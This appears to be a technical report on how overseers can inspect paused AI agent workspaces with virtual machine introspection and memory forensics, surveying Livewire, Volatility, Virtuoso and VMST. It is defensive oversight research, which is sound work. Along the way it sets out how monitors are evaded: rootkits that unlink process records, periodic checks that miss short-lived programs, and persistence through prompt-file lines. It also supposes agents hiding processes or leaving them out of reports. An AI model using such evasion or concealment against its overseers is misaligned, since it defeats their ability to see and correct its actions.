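# Inspecting Paused AI Agent Workspaces with Virtual Machine Introspection and Memory Forensics

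## What a paused agent workspace holds and what can be read from outside

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools to run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Its workspace, which vendors often call a "sandbox", is the real or simulated computer where those commands run and those files are stored. Operators like to use a simulated computer, called a virtual machine, because they can isolate, pause and copy it. An overseer can also examine such a copy, using two established techniques from computer security. Virtual machine introspection (VMI) reads a virtual machine's state from outside to learn what is happening inside. Memory forensics reconstructs processes, files and connections from a copy of a computer's memory. Researchers developed both largely to find software that conceals itself, and both might show an overseer things in a workspace that the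 AI agent leaves out of its own reports.

### The step cycle

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition that an AI agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and writes the loop out as an algorithm. A program around the model, called the harness, waits for an event such as a user's message or a scheduled trigger. It builds a prompt from standing instructions, stored memories, tool descriptions and the session's history, and sends this to the model. If the model's answer contains a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. Each such round is called a step, and the loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the number of steps reaches a set maximum.

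The model and the workspace usually run on different machines. In the coding example in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model runs on a server with graphics processors and the workspace on a physically separate one. The harness can run in either place or in a third. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first put everything into one container and later moved the harness and the session log out, so that the harness now calls the workspace like any other tool. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* treats running the harness inside the workspace as a convenience for prototypes. If the harness is inside, an overseer who copies the workspace may also get the conversation with the model. Otherwise, the overseer has to get the conversation elsewhere.

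While the model computes, the workspace has no new command to run. The share of run time this takes depends on the task. Across the benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounted for 71–98% of total run time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that for AI agents that write code in containers, model reasoning took only 40–45% of task time, tools took 13–24% and startup took the rest. Benchmarks also leave out the longest waits, because each step begins as soon as the last one ends. Chang and colleagues also studied a day of real use, covering 35,037 sessions of a deployed coding application. The median session spent only 20% of its lifetime on model and tool work combined. It spent the rest waiting for a person's approval, a subordinate AI agent's result or the next instruction. Most of these waits lasted one to ten minutes, and some lasted overnight.

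That leaves plenty of time for an inspection, but a workspace that is waiting for the model isn't necessarily paused. A background program that the AI agent started three steps earlier keeps running unless someone pauses the machine. Cloud companies have a commercial reason to pause it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers virtual machines for AI-generated code that customers can suspend when idle, including while "waiting for AI", with memory and disk preserved.

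### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

A process is a running program together with its memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts and stops processes and records which ones exist, which files they have open and which network connections they hold. When a user requests a list of running programs, the kernel builds it from these records. Software that alters the kernel can therefore return a false list to every other program on the machine, including security tools. A rootkit is software that hides itself or other programs, often in this way.

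A virtual machine, or guest, is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including a kernel. It runs on a physical host under a hypervisor, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as a collection of software modules that virtualizes processor, memory, network and storage. The guest's memory is part of the host's memory, and the hypervisor can normally read all of the guest's memory, including the guest kernel's records, without the guest's cooperation. A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few devices, so that it starts and pauses quickly. AWS builds its service on Firecracker, a hypervisor for microVMs.

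A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It is a group of processes that has its own view of the files and of other processes but runs on the host's kernel. An overseer on that host needs no introspection, because the host's kernel already lists everything in the container. However, software that compromises the shared kernel also compromises the overseer's source of information. In AWS's microVMs, no two sessions share a kernel, so the overseer may have reason to distrust only the guest's kernel, and the overseer's tools run beneath it. Operators can also place containers inside a virtual machine, and the hypervisor can still read the memory of both.

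### What a snapshot keeps

A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's state at one moment. *Disk Images*, in the manual for the open-source machine emulator QEMU, defines a full snapshot as processor state, memory, device state and the contents of all writable disks. The memory holds the running processes, the kernel's records and any data that programs have not yet written to disk. The processor state includes the registers, small stores inside the processor that show which instruction it had reached and where to find the tables for interpreting memory. For AWS's microVMs, *Working with snapshots* lists the root filesystem, open file handles, network connections and the memory of all running processes, including background services and scheduled jobs.

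A disk-only snapshot keeps only the files from that list. *Filesystem-only snapshots*, from E2B, a company that hosts workspaces for AI agents, illustrates this with a small program that writes a text file, starts a background process that does nothing for ten minutes, pauses the workspace without saving memory and then resumes it. Resuming reboots the workspace, so the file is still there but the process is gone. An overseer who had only that snapshot could not have found the process with any tool.

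A "snapshot" can contain files, memory or both, depending on the system. In OpenAI's development kit, it means saved files from which a new workspace can start. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods in use. Copying a directory or committing a container saves files but not processes. Firecracker's own snapshot saves memory but not the disk, which must be copied separately, as AWS's service evidently does. E2B saves both memory and disk by default.

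Dong and colleagues insist that the memory and disk copies must come from the same moment. A process's memory contains open files, cached contents and assumptions about which packages are on the disk, so a mismatch leaves the process working with files that have changed or vanished. They are writing about rolling an AI agent back to an earlier state, but the requirement also applies to inspection. Memory and disk copies taken a few seconds apart can differ for innocent reasons, and an overseer checking for discrepancies will then get false alarms.

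### Three things an overseer might look for

Staged payloads, hidden processes and persistence mechanisms leave traces in different places. A staged payload is code or data put in place for later use. A hidden process is a running program missing from the lists the operating system normally reports. A persistence mechanism makes a program or an instruction take effect again after a restart or in a later session.

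| Target | In memory | On disk | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged payload | If a process has loaded it, or never wrote it to disk | Usually, as a file | A clean-up script that an AI agent writes in its third step and runs in its thirtieth |
| Hidden process | Yes: its code and data, and the kernel's bookkeeping for it | Sometimes: the program file it started from | A ten-minute timer that the process list omits |
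| Persistence mechanism | Often: the settings that a running scheduler has loaded | Usually: a scheduled job, a start-up entry or a file of instructions | A nightly job that deletes old log files |

The clean-up script and the nightly job are ordinary work. AI agents that write software routinely install packages and edit files for later use, so finding a staged payload on a disk mostly means judging what a file is for, which can't be determined from the raw bytes alone. A hidden process is easier to detect in this respect, because its absence from a process list is evidence. If an overseer can obtain the list of processes in two independent ways, any difference between the lists needs explaining. Security researchers call this cross-view comparison.

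Persistence in an AI agent can come from a sentence of text instead of a program. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on its user's own machine, and three similar systems. All four keep the agent's identity and the user's preferences in plain text files that feed into the prompt. Adding a line that asks the agent to address the user by first name can change its behaviour in later sessions without any change to the code. Pirch and colleagues point out that these files guide the model but don't enforce anything, so the effect is less certain than that of a scheduled job. However, a scanner built to recognise malicious programs has no basis for flagging such a line. These systems also have scheduled triggers, which can start the agent's loop without a message from the user.

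When an operator resumes a workspace from a full snapshot, its processes continue where they stopped, so a background process can last from one session into the next with nothing on disk to restart it. AWS starts many microVMs from one saved image, and a process that was running when AWS captured the image will be running in each of them. A reboot would end a process that exists only in memory. If a system resumes from snapshots and never reboots, an overseer who searches only the disk for persistence mechanisms will miss such a process.

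### What lies outside the workspace

A workspace snapshot does not contain the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the internal computation that led to an action, unless the model runs on the workspace machine itself, which is unusual. Both are normally on the model's servers. A snapshot can show that the AI agent wrote a script, and perhaps when, but not why. The session log is the obvious place to look for the reason, but in Anthropic's design it is also stored outside the workspace.

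Effects on outside services are also missing. If an AI agent sends an e-mail or uploads code to a shared repository, the workspace may keep a draft or a local copy, but only the receiving service or a system along the way records what happened at the other end. Anthropic routes calls to many external tools through a proxy, which fetches the credentials from a vault that the workspace cannot reach. A record of those calls would have to come from the proxy. Remote storage is easier to overlook. OpenAI's kit can make a cloud storage folder appear inside the workspace like any other directory, but its snapshots skip such folders, so the overseer's copy lacks files that the AI agent can see.

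A single workspace may also not contain all the relevant evidence. Anthropic built its system so that one model can direct several workspaces and hand them over to other models. A payload might be in one workspace and the job that uses it in another, so each snapshot would show only one of the two.

### Two ways of reading a machine from outside

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed virtual machine introspection in 2003. *RealmEye* (2026) describes it as a trusted hypervisor reading the guest's memory and registers from outside to detect attacks on the guest's kernel. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), a translation of a Japanese survey from 2012, lists three advantages: software in the guest cannot modify the observer's code, the hypervisor can observe the guest's entire state, and it can intercept code that the guest issues. However,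 a monitor inside the guest can ask the kernel for a list of processes, while an observer outside gets bytes and must work out which of them make up the list. This difficulty is known as the semantic gap. The survey also distinguishes observation at intervals from observation triggered by events in the guest. Inspecting a workspace between steps is observation at intervals, so if a program starts and finishes within one step, the overseer can see only what it left behind. Introspection also requires a hypervisor that is trustworthy and able to read the guest. *RealmEye* deals with confidential virtual machines, where this assumption fails because the processor protects the guest's memory even from the hypervisor.

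Memory forensics starts from a copy of memory, such as one from a seized laptop, a crashed server or a virtual machine's snapshot. The analyst's software locates the kernel's records in the copy and uses them to rebuild the lists of processes, open files and connections. Hashimoto and colleagues count Volatility, a well-known memory forensics tool, as an example of introspection at intervals, and for a paused virtual machine there is little difference between the two fields. Copying a running computer's memory takes time, and the records change during the copying. Pausing the guest prevents this. Analysts can also re-examine a stored copy months later with better tools, though it doesn't show what the machine would have done next.

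In the security literature, "agent" often has an older meaning: a monitoring program installed inside the machine being monitored. Vendors call tools that don't need such a program "agentless", a term unrelated to language models. "In-guest monitor" is a less ambiguous name for the program.

Eight cases bear on whether an overseer who can read a paused workspace's memory and disk from outside can find a staged payload, a hidden process or a persistence mechanism, even when software inside the workspace has altered the records the search depends on. The cases range from the first introspection system, in 2003, to monitors and snapshot systems built for AI agents in 2026.

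## Livewire, the first virtual machine introspection system

In the early 2000s, intrusion detection programs usually ran either on the computer they monitored or on the network. A monitor on the computer can read processes, files and logs directly, but an intruder who takes over the operating system can disable it or feed it false data. A network monitor is harder for an intruder to reach, but it can only infer what is happening inside the machine from its traffic. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003) proposed running the computer as a virtual machine and putting the monitor outside it, on the hypervisor's side. Their prototype, Livewire, was the first hypervisor-based monitoring system, according to *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring* (Bauman, Ayoade and Lin, 2015).

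An intruder can evade a monitor by disguising activity so that the monitor doesn't recognise it, or attack the monitor by tampering with it or with something it relies on. A monitor is harder to evade if it sees more of the machine and harder to attack if it is isolated from the machine, but designers usually had to give up some of one to get the other. Some moved their monitors into the kernel, which helped only partly because many operating systems let a privileged user write to kernel memory. Monitors of both kinds also tended to leave the machine running unwatched if they crashed, whereas a hypervisor can suspend the guest until the monitor restarts.

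### Isolation, inspection and interposition

Livewire depends on three properties of hypervisors. Isolation keeps software in the guest from tampering with a monitor in the hypervisor or in another virtual machine. Inspection gives the hypervisor access to all of the guest's registers, memory and storage. Interposition means the hypervisor already has to step in when the guest performs certain operations, such as executing privileged instructions, so a monitor can detect these operations as they happen and stop them.

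Examining a paused workspace requires isolation and inspection, but interposition is useful only while the guest runs. Garfinkel and Rosenblum also briefly discuss saved copies. They write that because a hypervisor holds the guest's complete state in software, an analyst could compare a guest with a suspended one known to be good, analyse it off-line, or keep a compromised machine for forensic work. They tested only running guests.

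Livewire's design assumes that intruders will find the hypervisor hard to compromise. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argue that a hypervisor has a simpler interface than an operating system and much less code, and they cite two research hypervisors of about 30,000 lines each. Production hypervisors are larger. In *SoK*, a 2014 review of introspection research, Jain, Baig and colleagues counted half a million lines in the Xen hypervisor, against 12 million in the Linux kernel. They also found 24 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in Xen from 2006 to early 2014, and 903 in Linux. These figures still favour the hypervisor, but 24 vulnerabilities in eight years mean that its isolation is not absolute.

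### The parts of Livewire

Livewire has three main parts: an interface to the hypervisor, a library that interprets the guest's operating system, and a policy engine that runs the checks.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum built Livewire's hypervisor by modifying VMware Workstation, a commercial product that runs on an ordinary Linux system. The hypervisor's interface accepts three kinds of command. Inspection commands read memory, registers and device settings. Monitor commands set up notifications for particular events, such as a write to a given range of memory. Administrative commands suspend, resume, checkpoint or reboot the guest.

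The library deals with the semantic gap. Suppose a check has to establish whether someone has altered the running copy of sshd, the program that handles remote log-ins. The hypervisor can supply any page of the guest's memory, but it has no information about which pages hold sshd's code or which parts of that code are still on disk. The library works this out from knowledge of the guest's kernel. Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted it from crash, a tool for examining the memory of Linux kernels that had failed, and took the layout of the kernel's records from the debugging information in the kernel's program file. They saw little difference between running such a tool inside a guest and running it outside. This approach saved a great deal of work, but it requires a kernel with debugging information, which operators often don't have. Bauman and colleagues found that only five of 64 projects published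 between 2003 and 2014 used this approach. Later tools obtained the same knowledge in other ways.

The policy engine, written in Python, determines from the results whether an intruder has compromised the guest, and can then report this, suspend the guest or reboot it. The checks are short because the library does the interpretation. Most of the periodic ones took fewer than 50 lines of code, and the longest took 130.

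### Periodic and event-triggered checks

Garfinkel and Rosenblum wrote six checks, four of which run periodically:

- The cross-view check, which they call the "lie detector", compares the kernel's records in memory with the output of the guest's own tools.
- The integrity check computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each page of a running program's code and compares it with the hash of a good copy.
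- The signature check searches all of the guest's memory for strings of bytes that occur in known malicious programs.
- The raw socket check looks for programs with a kind of low-level network access that some backdoors use. A few diagnostic tools use it too.

The other two run only when the hypervisor detects a particular event. The first makes the kernel's code and some of its most sensitive tables read-only, and halts the guest if anything tries to change them. The second prevents the network card from entering promiscuous mode, in which it picks up traffic meant for other machines, and from using an unapproved hardware address.

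An event-triggered check can prevent a change, while a periodic check can only discover it later and, as Jain and colleagues point out, reliably finds only lasting changes. However, intercepting frequent events adds a lot of overhead. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore chose events that almost always indicate misuse and left out routine ones such as system calls, the requests that programs constantly make to the kernel.

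Livewire's periodic checks use no information that only a hypervisor can get. Garfinkel and Rosenblum developed some of them by running Livewire inside the guest it was monitoring. The benefit of moving the checks outside the guest is protection from the intruder.

### Cross-view comparison, with an example

Suppose an intruder has hidden one of a guest's five running processes. Livewire connects to the guest through a remote shell and runs ps, the standard command for listing processes, and the output shows four. At about the same time, its library reads the kernel's records from memory and finds five.

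| Process number | Program | Listed by ps | In the kernel's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | init | Yes | Yes |
| 212 | sshd | Yes | Yes |
| 230 | cron | Yes | Yes |
| 305 | updater | No | Yes |
| 318 | bash | Yes | Yes |

Process 305 appears in only one list, so Livewire reports tampering. The intruder could have replaced ps, altered a library that ps uses, or changed the part of the kernel that supplies its data. The comparison detects all three, and the investigator doesn't need to know in advance which one happened. The comparison does not show what process 305 does. "Updater" could be a backdoor or a harmless program that a faulty tool leaves out. Livewire makes the same kind of comparison for network connections and network settings.

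The comparison can raise a false alarm if process 305 starts after ps has finished but before the library reads memory. Garfinkel and Rosenblum worried about such false alarms but had none in practice. Missing a hidden process is more serious. This happens if the intruder has also removed process 305 from the records that the library reads, because both lists then contain four processes and Livewire reports nothing. Bauman and colleagues make the same point about Linux, where following the kernel's list finds every running process only if nobody has tampered with the list.

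### Attacks and results

The test guest ran Debian Linux with 256 megabytes of memory. Garfinkel and Rosenblum downloaded, installed and ran one publicly available attack at a time, restoring the guest to a clean state after each one. They mention nine representative attacks, but their table lists eight: three kernel rootkits (knark, adore and SUCKIT), two rootkits that work outside the kernel (t0rn and lrk5), a backdoor, a worm and a packet sniffer, which records network traffic.

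| Check | Runs | What it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-view | Periodically | Rootkits inside and outside the kernel, all of which could hide processes |
| Integrity | Periodically | t0rn and lrk5, through their altered copies of sshd and another network service |
| Signature | Periodically | Every attack for which it had a signature |
| Raw socket | Periodically | The backdoor in the table and a similar one |
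| Kernel memory protection | On an event | knark, adore and SUCKIT, which it stopped from installing |
| Network card | On an event | The packet sniffers, which it stopped from working |

At least one check detected or prevented each of the eight attacks. Five of the attacks set off two or more checks, according to the row-by-row results reprinted in *Paradigms for Virtualization Based Host Security* (Garfinkel, 2010). This is good evidence that the design works against ordinary attacks of its time. It is much weaker evidence that the design works against an intruder who expects introspection, because the attacks predated Livewire and Garfinkel and Rosenblum changed them only enough to run them. Garfinkel and Rosenblum don't give a false alarm rate, but they mention several early false alarms from the signature check, which searched for the word "adore". That word works well enough for a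 scanner that reads a few selected files, but it is too common for one that reads all of memory.

The signature check also came closest to finding a staged payload, because it often found malicious code before anyone had run it. The code was either in the memory of the program downloading it or in the kernel's cache of recently used files. That cache doesn't keep everything, so a memory scan would probably miss a file that had sat untouched on disk for days. A signature check would also miss a script that an AI agent had just written for its task, because the script would have no known signature.

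None of the six checks looked for scheduled jobs or start-up entries, the usual persistence mechanisms. The integrity check came closest, because it caught altered services of a kind that normally starts with the machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum suggest that existing tools for checking files on disk could also run outside the guest, but they did not try this.

### Measured overhead

Garfinkel and Rosenblum measured Livewire's overhead on a laptop with a 1.8-gigahertz processor. When the event-triggered checks were active but nothing triggered them, unpacking the Linux source code took no measurable extra time. They tested the periodic checks by copying the source code between directories while running each check at various intervals. They show these results only in a graph whose time axis runs from 14 to 22 seconds, so the slowest run took less than 60% longer than the copy without Livewire.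 Checking less often generally reduced the overhead, and the timings became erratic at short intervals.

A paused workspace has no work to slow down, so the overhead that matters is the inspection time. Jain and colleagues report that searching a snapshot of kernel memory takes from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, depending on the method. The fastest searches could fit between almost any two steps of an AI agent, but one that takes minutes would need a longer break, such as when the agent needs a person's approval.

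### Limits the authors admitted

Garfinkel and Rosenblum's most serious concern was that an intruder could fool the library, which assumes that the running kernel matches the debugging information. If an intruder changes the kernel so that they no longer match, the library can read the wrong location and detect nothing. Intruders had already fooled in-guest checkers this way, and the checkers kept verifying a table that the kernel had stopped using. Livewire's memory protection blocks the most obvious versions of this attack, but many important records have to change during normal operation, and Livewire left these unprotected. Garfinkel and Rosenblum consider the problem fundamental to introspection, and Jain and colleagues found that the solutions available in 2014 still assumed a benign guest kernel. The signature check is less vulnerable because it searches the bytes without relying on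 the kernel's layout.

An intruder who controls the guest can also fill its memory with malformed records that crash the monitor, trap it in an endless loop or take it over. The library is the most exposed part because it reads this data first and is written in C, where the bugs that such records exploit are common. Livewire therefore runs the library as a separate process that can do little except read the guest's memory and registers, and the policy engine restarts it if it hangs. Software that reads a stored snapshot needs the same precautions, because any malformed records are copied into the snapshot.

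Garfinkel and Rosenblum also accepted that software in the guest can detect that it is running on a virtual machine, because some operations take noticeably different amounts of time there. They thought it impractical to hide this difference. Timing might also reveal the monitor's activity. The worst outcome would be a compromise of the hypervisor itself, and they expected most of the flaws that would allow this to be in the code that handles virtual devices.

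### Which checks work on a paused machine

Three of Livewire's periodic checks would work on a paused guest or a stored snapshot of its memory. The signature check needs only the bytes in memory. The raw socket check needs the kernel's records as well, and the integrity check also needs hashes of good copies of the programs. The integrity check skips any code that is not in memory at the time, so it could miss a change there.

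Only half of the cross-view check works on a paused guest. The library can read the kernel's records, but the guest cannot run ps until it resumes. An overseer could collect the output of ps just before the pause, but processes that start or end in between could cause false alarms. Jain and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't require the guest to run anything: scanning all of memory for anything that resembles a process record and comparing the results with the kernel's list.

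Both event-triggered checks need a running guest. An overseer could still compare the kernel's tables in a snapshot with known-good copies, but this would reveal a change only after it had taken effect.

Pausing also helps with reading the kernel's records safely while the kernel is in the middle of changing them, a problem that Garfinkel and Rosenblum left open. But Sentanoe warns in a doctoral dissertation on introspection that frequent pauses slow the guest down. A pause may also come when the kernel has only partly updated a list. Jain and colleagues say such partial updates can cause false positives in searches for hidden processes, so an overseer who finds a discrepancy in one snapshot has reason to check whether it persists in the next.

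## Volatility, Virtuoso and VMST: turning raw memory into a list of processes

Livewire depended on a kernel with debugging information. Most later projects did without it and had to find another way to map raw bytes to the operating system objects they represent, a problem known as the semantic gap.

*Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer, 2025) gives the example of getpid, a Linux call that returns the number of the process making it. A programmer working inside the guest needs only that call, but an observer outside has no equivalent and must know where the kernel keeps its record of the process, which bytes hold the number, and how to get from one record to the next. Most of these details are specific to one kernel version.

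### A worked example with three processes

Suppose an overseer pauses a small Linux guest with three running processes and saves its memory to a file. To keep the arithmetic simple, this invented machine divides its memory into pages of 1,000 bytes, whereas an ordinary PC uses pages of 4,096. An analysis tool recovers the process list as follows:

1. It searches the file for the line of text that contains the kernel's version number.
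2. It loads the kernel profile for that version, a file giving the addresses and layouts of the kernel's data structures. This profile puts the first process record at address 7,200. In every record, the process number is 10 bytes from the start, the name 20 bytes and the address of the next record 40 bytes.
3. It finds the page table. The address 7,200 is a virtual address, the kind that software uses, and it differs from the physical address, the data's actual position in memory. The page table, which is itself in memory, converts one into the other. On x86 processors, the type in most PCs, a register called CR3 holds the table's location. If the snapshot doesn't include the registers, the tool has to scan memory for the table.
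4. It translates the address. 7,200 is byte 200 of virtual page 7, and the page table places virtual page 7 in physical page 3. The record therefore starts at byte 3,200 of the file.
5. It reads the record and follows the link. Byte 3,210 holds the process number 1, byte 3,220 the name "init" and byte 3,240 the next address, 9,500. The tool translates that address and repeats the step.

| Virtual address | Physical address | Process number | Name | Next record |
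|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 | 3,200 | 1 | init | 9,500 |
| 9,500 | 5,500 | 212 | sshd | 8,100 |
| 8,100 | 1,100 | 305 | python | 7,200 |

The last record links back to 7,200, so the tool stops with a list of three processes. If the memory held a fourth record that no other record linked to, this method would miss it. Real page tables have several levels and real records have many more fields, but the procedure is the same.

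### Why profiles go out of date

Suppose an update adds a 10-byte field just before the link, which moves the link from byte 40 to byte 50 of each record. With the old profile, the tool reads the new field at byte 3,240 and treats its contents as an address. If the contents are 4,600 and the page table has no entry for page 4, the tool stops after one process. If it has one, the tool may list a process that doesn't exist.

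Such changes are common. Inoue, Adelstein and colleagues (2011) point out in *Automatically Bridging the Semantic Gap using C Interpreter* that vendors often patch operating systems, and that Linux distributors and even individual users customise their kernels. Sanna, Maiorca and Giacinto (2026) write in *An Explainable Memory Forensics Approach for Malware Analysis* that minor changes to a kernel's configuration are enough to shift the layout.

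Sanna and colleagues also describe how analysts now make a profile for Volatility, the open-source tool that most of the research uses. They compiled an Android kernel, a variant of Linux, and kept the kernel program with its debugging information and a list of the addresses of its functions and variables. The program dwarf2json converted these into a profile for Volatility 3, the current version. The profile has to come from the exact kernel that was running. For Windows, Volatility 3 finds the necessary information automatically. Volatility 2 had no profile for Windows 11, so Sanna and colleagues could not use it on their Windows images.

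An overseer of AI agents may find it easier to get the right profile than an investigator with a seized laptop. An operator who starts every workspace from one saved image knows which kernel the image contains and can prepare the profile in advance. The operator needs a new profile only when the image's kernel changes.

### Forensic tools on running guests

By 2011, forensic tools could already extract processes, open files and network connections from copies of memory, while introspection researchers were still writing their own code to do the same. In *Leveraging Forensic Tools for Virtual Machine Introspection* (2011), Dolan-Gavitt, Payne and Lee connected the two fields by building two interfaces on top of XenAccess, a library that reads the memory of guests running on the Xen hypervisor.

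One interface, written in 156 lines of code, makes a running guest's memory look like an ordinary file on the host, so any tool that reads memory files can examine the guest without being modified. The other, an extension to Volatility of about 80 lines, also gives Volatility the value of the CR3 register, so Volatility can translate addresses without first scanning for the page table. XenAccess later became LibVMI, a library that also supports the KVM hypervisor and saved memory files.

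Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested the interfaces on a guest running Windows XP. They installed seven malicious programs, including some that sent spam and some that faked clicks on advertisements. In each case they picked out the suspicious traffic with a network analyser, then used Volatility to identify the process that had sent it. They also installed three rootkits and ran Memoryze, a free forensic tool, through the file interface. Memoryze detected each rootkit's changes to the kernel's system call table.

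They then rebuilt VMWall, an existing firewall that runs outside the guest and allows traffic only from approved programs. The original has 1,094 lines of C, while the new version has 68 lines of Python and took about an hour to write. The comparison overstates the saving, because it leaves out Volatility's own code and Python programs are usually shorter than C programs. However, other people had already written Volatility and had to maintain it.

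Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues didn't consider this a general solution. Many of the tools at the time supported only Windows XP with one specific service pack. An overseer who already has a snapshot of a paused workspace can give the file straight to the forensic tool, without needing either interface.

### Virtuoso

Forensic tools still depend on someone working out each kernel's layout. In *Virtuoso* (2011), Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues complain that an operating system patch often breaks these tools, so that administrators must choose between an up-to-date system and working introspection. Their system, also called Virtuoso, takes the necessary knowledge from the operating system's own code:

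1. A programmer writes a short training program that requests the information in the normal way, for example by asking Windows for a list of processes.
2. A modified version of the QEMU emulator runs the program several times and records every instruction that the processor executes, including those in the kernel.
3. Virtuoso removes unrelated activity and works backwards from the output, keeping only the instructions that helped to produce it. For the Windows process list, this reduced one recording from 302,082 operations to 75,141.
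4. It merges several recordings, because a single run rarely takes every path through the code.
5. It translates the result into a Volatility plug-in that reads the guest's memory from outside. If the original code would have written to memory, the plug-in writes to a private copy and leaves the guest unchanged.

The programmer doesn't need to know the layout of the records, because the recorded instructions already include it. In the example above, the kernel's code for finding the next process must read the bytes 40 places from the start of a record.

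Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues generated 17 introspection programs for Windows XP, Ubuntu Linux and Haiku, a little-used operating system that they chose partly because none of them knew how its kernel worked. Sixteen gave correct results on a test image. The other, which reads the time on Haiku, needs the value of a processor counter that isn't in a memory image, and it worked once they supplied that value.

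The programs were less reliable when the guest's state differed from the states in training. For the Windows process list, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues made 24 recordings at five-minute intervals, built programs from random selections of one to twelve recordings and tested each program on the remaining images. The average success rate stayed between 60% and 90% and rose with the number of recordings. But a program built from a single recording, made just after start-up, succeeded on all 24 images in a new test set. Windows works out a process's name only when some program first asks for it, so the code that does this was in the early recording but often missing from later ones. Such a gap is easy to fix once found, but users would have no reason to look for it until the program failed.

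To test Virtuoso's security, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues infected a Windows guest with Hacker Defender, a rootkit that alters the code of running programs, and had it hide a renamed copy of Notepad. The process disappeared from the Windows Task Manager. The program Virtuoso had generated on a clean machine listed both the hidden process and the rootkit's own process.

Listing processes took 0.45 seconds on Windows and 6.4 seconds on Linux, and the slowest program, which finds the file behind a given Linux process, took almost 21 seconds. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues thought this was too slow for continuous monitoring. The delay would matter less for workspaces, because waits in real coding sessions usually last longer than that.

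### VMST

A program generated by Virtuoso contains only code that ran during training. Fu and Lin avoided this limitation in *Space Traveling across VM* (2012) with VMST, a system that uses all of the original code. They reasoned that a utility such as ps has the same code on every machine with the same operating system, and that only the data differ. VMST therefore runs an unmodified ps in a trusted virtual machine with a clean copy of the inspected guest's operating system. When the trusted kernel looks up its process records, VMST supplies the records from the inspected guest's memory, which can be live or a snapshot.

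Deciding which data to replace is difficult because the trusted kernel also needs some of its own data, such as its hardware state and its stack, which records which function to return to. If VMST replaced those, the trusted machine would crash. VMST therefore follows every instruction and replaces data only during system calls that request information about the system, and even then it excludes anything that comes from the stack. It translates addresses with the watched machine's page table and, like Virtuoso, writes only to private copies.

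Fu and Lin ran 15 common utilities in the guest, took a snapshot, ran the same utilities through VMST and compared the outputs. Seven matched exactly. The other eight differed only because of the time between the two runs. For example, ps listed one process fewer through VMST because the first ps, which had listed itself, ended before the snapshot. Fu and Lin also tried VMST on 20 Linux kernels released between 2002 and 2011. Fourteen needed no changes to VMST, and the six oldest needed 53 extra lines of code because they located the current process differently. This is better evidence of generality than the tests of the other two approaches, but only for Linux. On Windows, Fu and Lin managed only to read a process number.

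The utilities took on average 9.3 times as long as they did without VMST, and ps about 20 times as long. A process-listing program that Fu and Lin wrote to run inside the trusted kernel slowed down by up to 500 times but still finished in 0.06 seconds.

### What each approach assumes about the guest

| Approach | Source of knowledge about the kernel | Needed for a new kernel | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
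| Forensic tools | Profiles and code that analysts prepare | A new profile, and sometimes new code | Kernels that nobody has prepared for |
| Virtuoso | Recorded runs on a clean copy of the guest's operating system | New recordings with the same training programs | Information that the operating system doesn't offer to programs; tasks that involve several processes or the disk |
| VMST | A clean copy of the guest's operating system, running in a trusted machine | The new version installed in the trusted machine | Files on the guest's disk; memory that the guest has moved to disk |

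Virtuoso and VMST don't run any of the guest's code, so a rootkit that works by altering code can't falsify their results. But all three approaches read the guest's data and depend on its kernel still arranging and linking its records in the expected way. In Fu and Lin's test with nine rootkits, running ps through VMST exposed processes hidden by rootkits that had redirected the kernel's code, but not processes that two other rootkits had hidden by removing them from the kernel's list.

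Fu and Lin caught these two with a 130-line program that repeatedly compared the list with the kernel's queue of processes ready to run, a form of cross-view comparison. This works only if the hidden process is in the queue at the moment of inspection, so one snapshot of a paused workspace may miss a process that a later one would reveal. Two rootkits that hid kernel modules, pieces of code added to a running kernel, escaped every check that followed the kernel's lists.

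None of the three approaches helps much with payloads staged on disk. A list of open files can show that a process is using a script, but neither Virtuoso nor VMST reads an unused script on the guest's disk.

### Analysis without a ready-made profile

Volatility is still the usual starting point for research on memory analysis, but several tools try to work without its profiles. *Exploring Runtime Evolution in Android* (2025) describes three of them. Katana works out the layout of Linux records by analysing the kernel's code, so it can handle unusual configurations and kernels that randomise their layouts. RAMAnalyzer also reconstructs the kernel's code from the memory image, and doesn't need the kernel version as input. DeepMem turns the image into a graph and uses a neural network to recognise kernel objects in it.

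Fellicious and colleagues measured how much knowledge of the layout helps machine learning find encryption keys in the memory of OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote log-ins. A classifier given only raw slices of memory found about 86% of the slices that contained keys, and about 94% of the slices it flagged did contain them. Another classifier, also given a map of which blocks of memory pointed to which others, found about 98% of the blocks with keys, and about 99% of the blocks it flagged contained keys.

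However, the better classifier depends on how OpenSSH arranges its data, and Fellicious and colleagues expect that it may need retraining if a new version changes that arrangement. A classifier can therefore have the same weakness as a profile, and it may be less likely to fail visibly. Fellicious and colleagues also extended their work to the memory of whole virtual machines, where they still relied on Volatility 3 to translate addresses.

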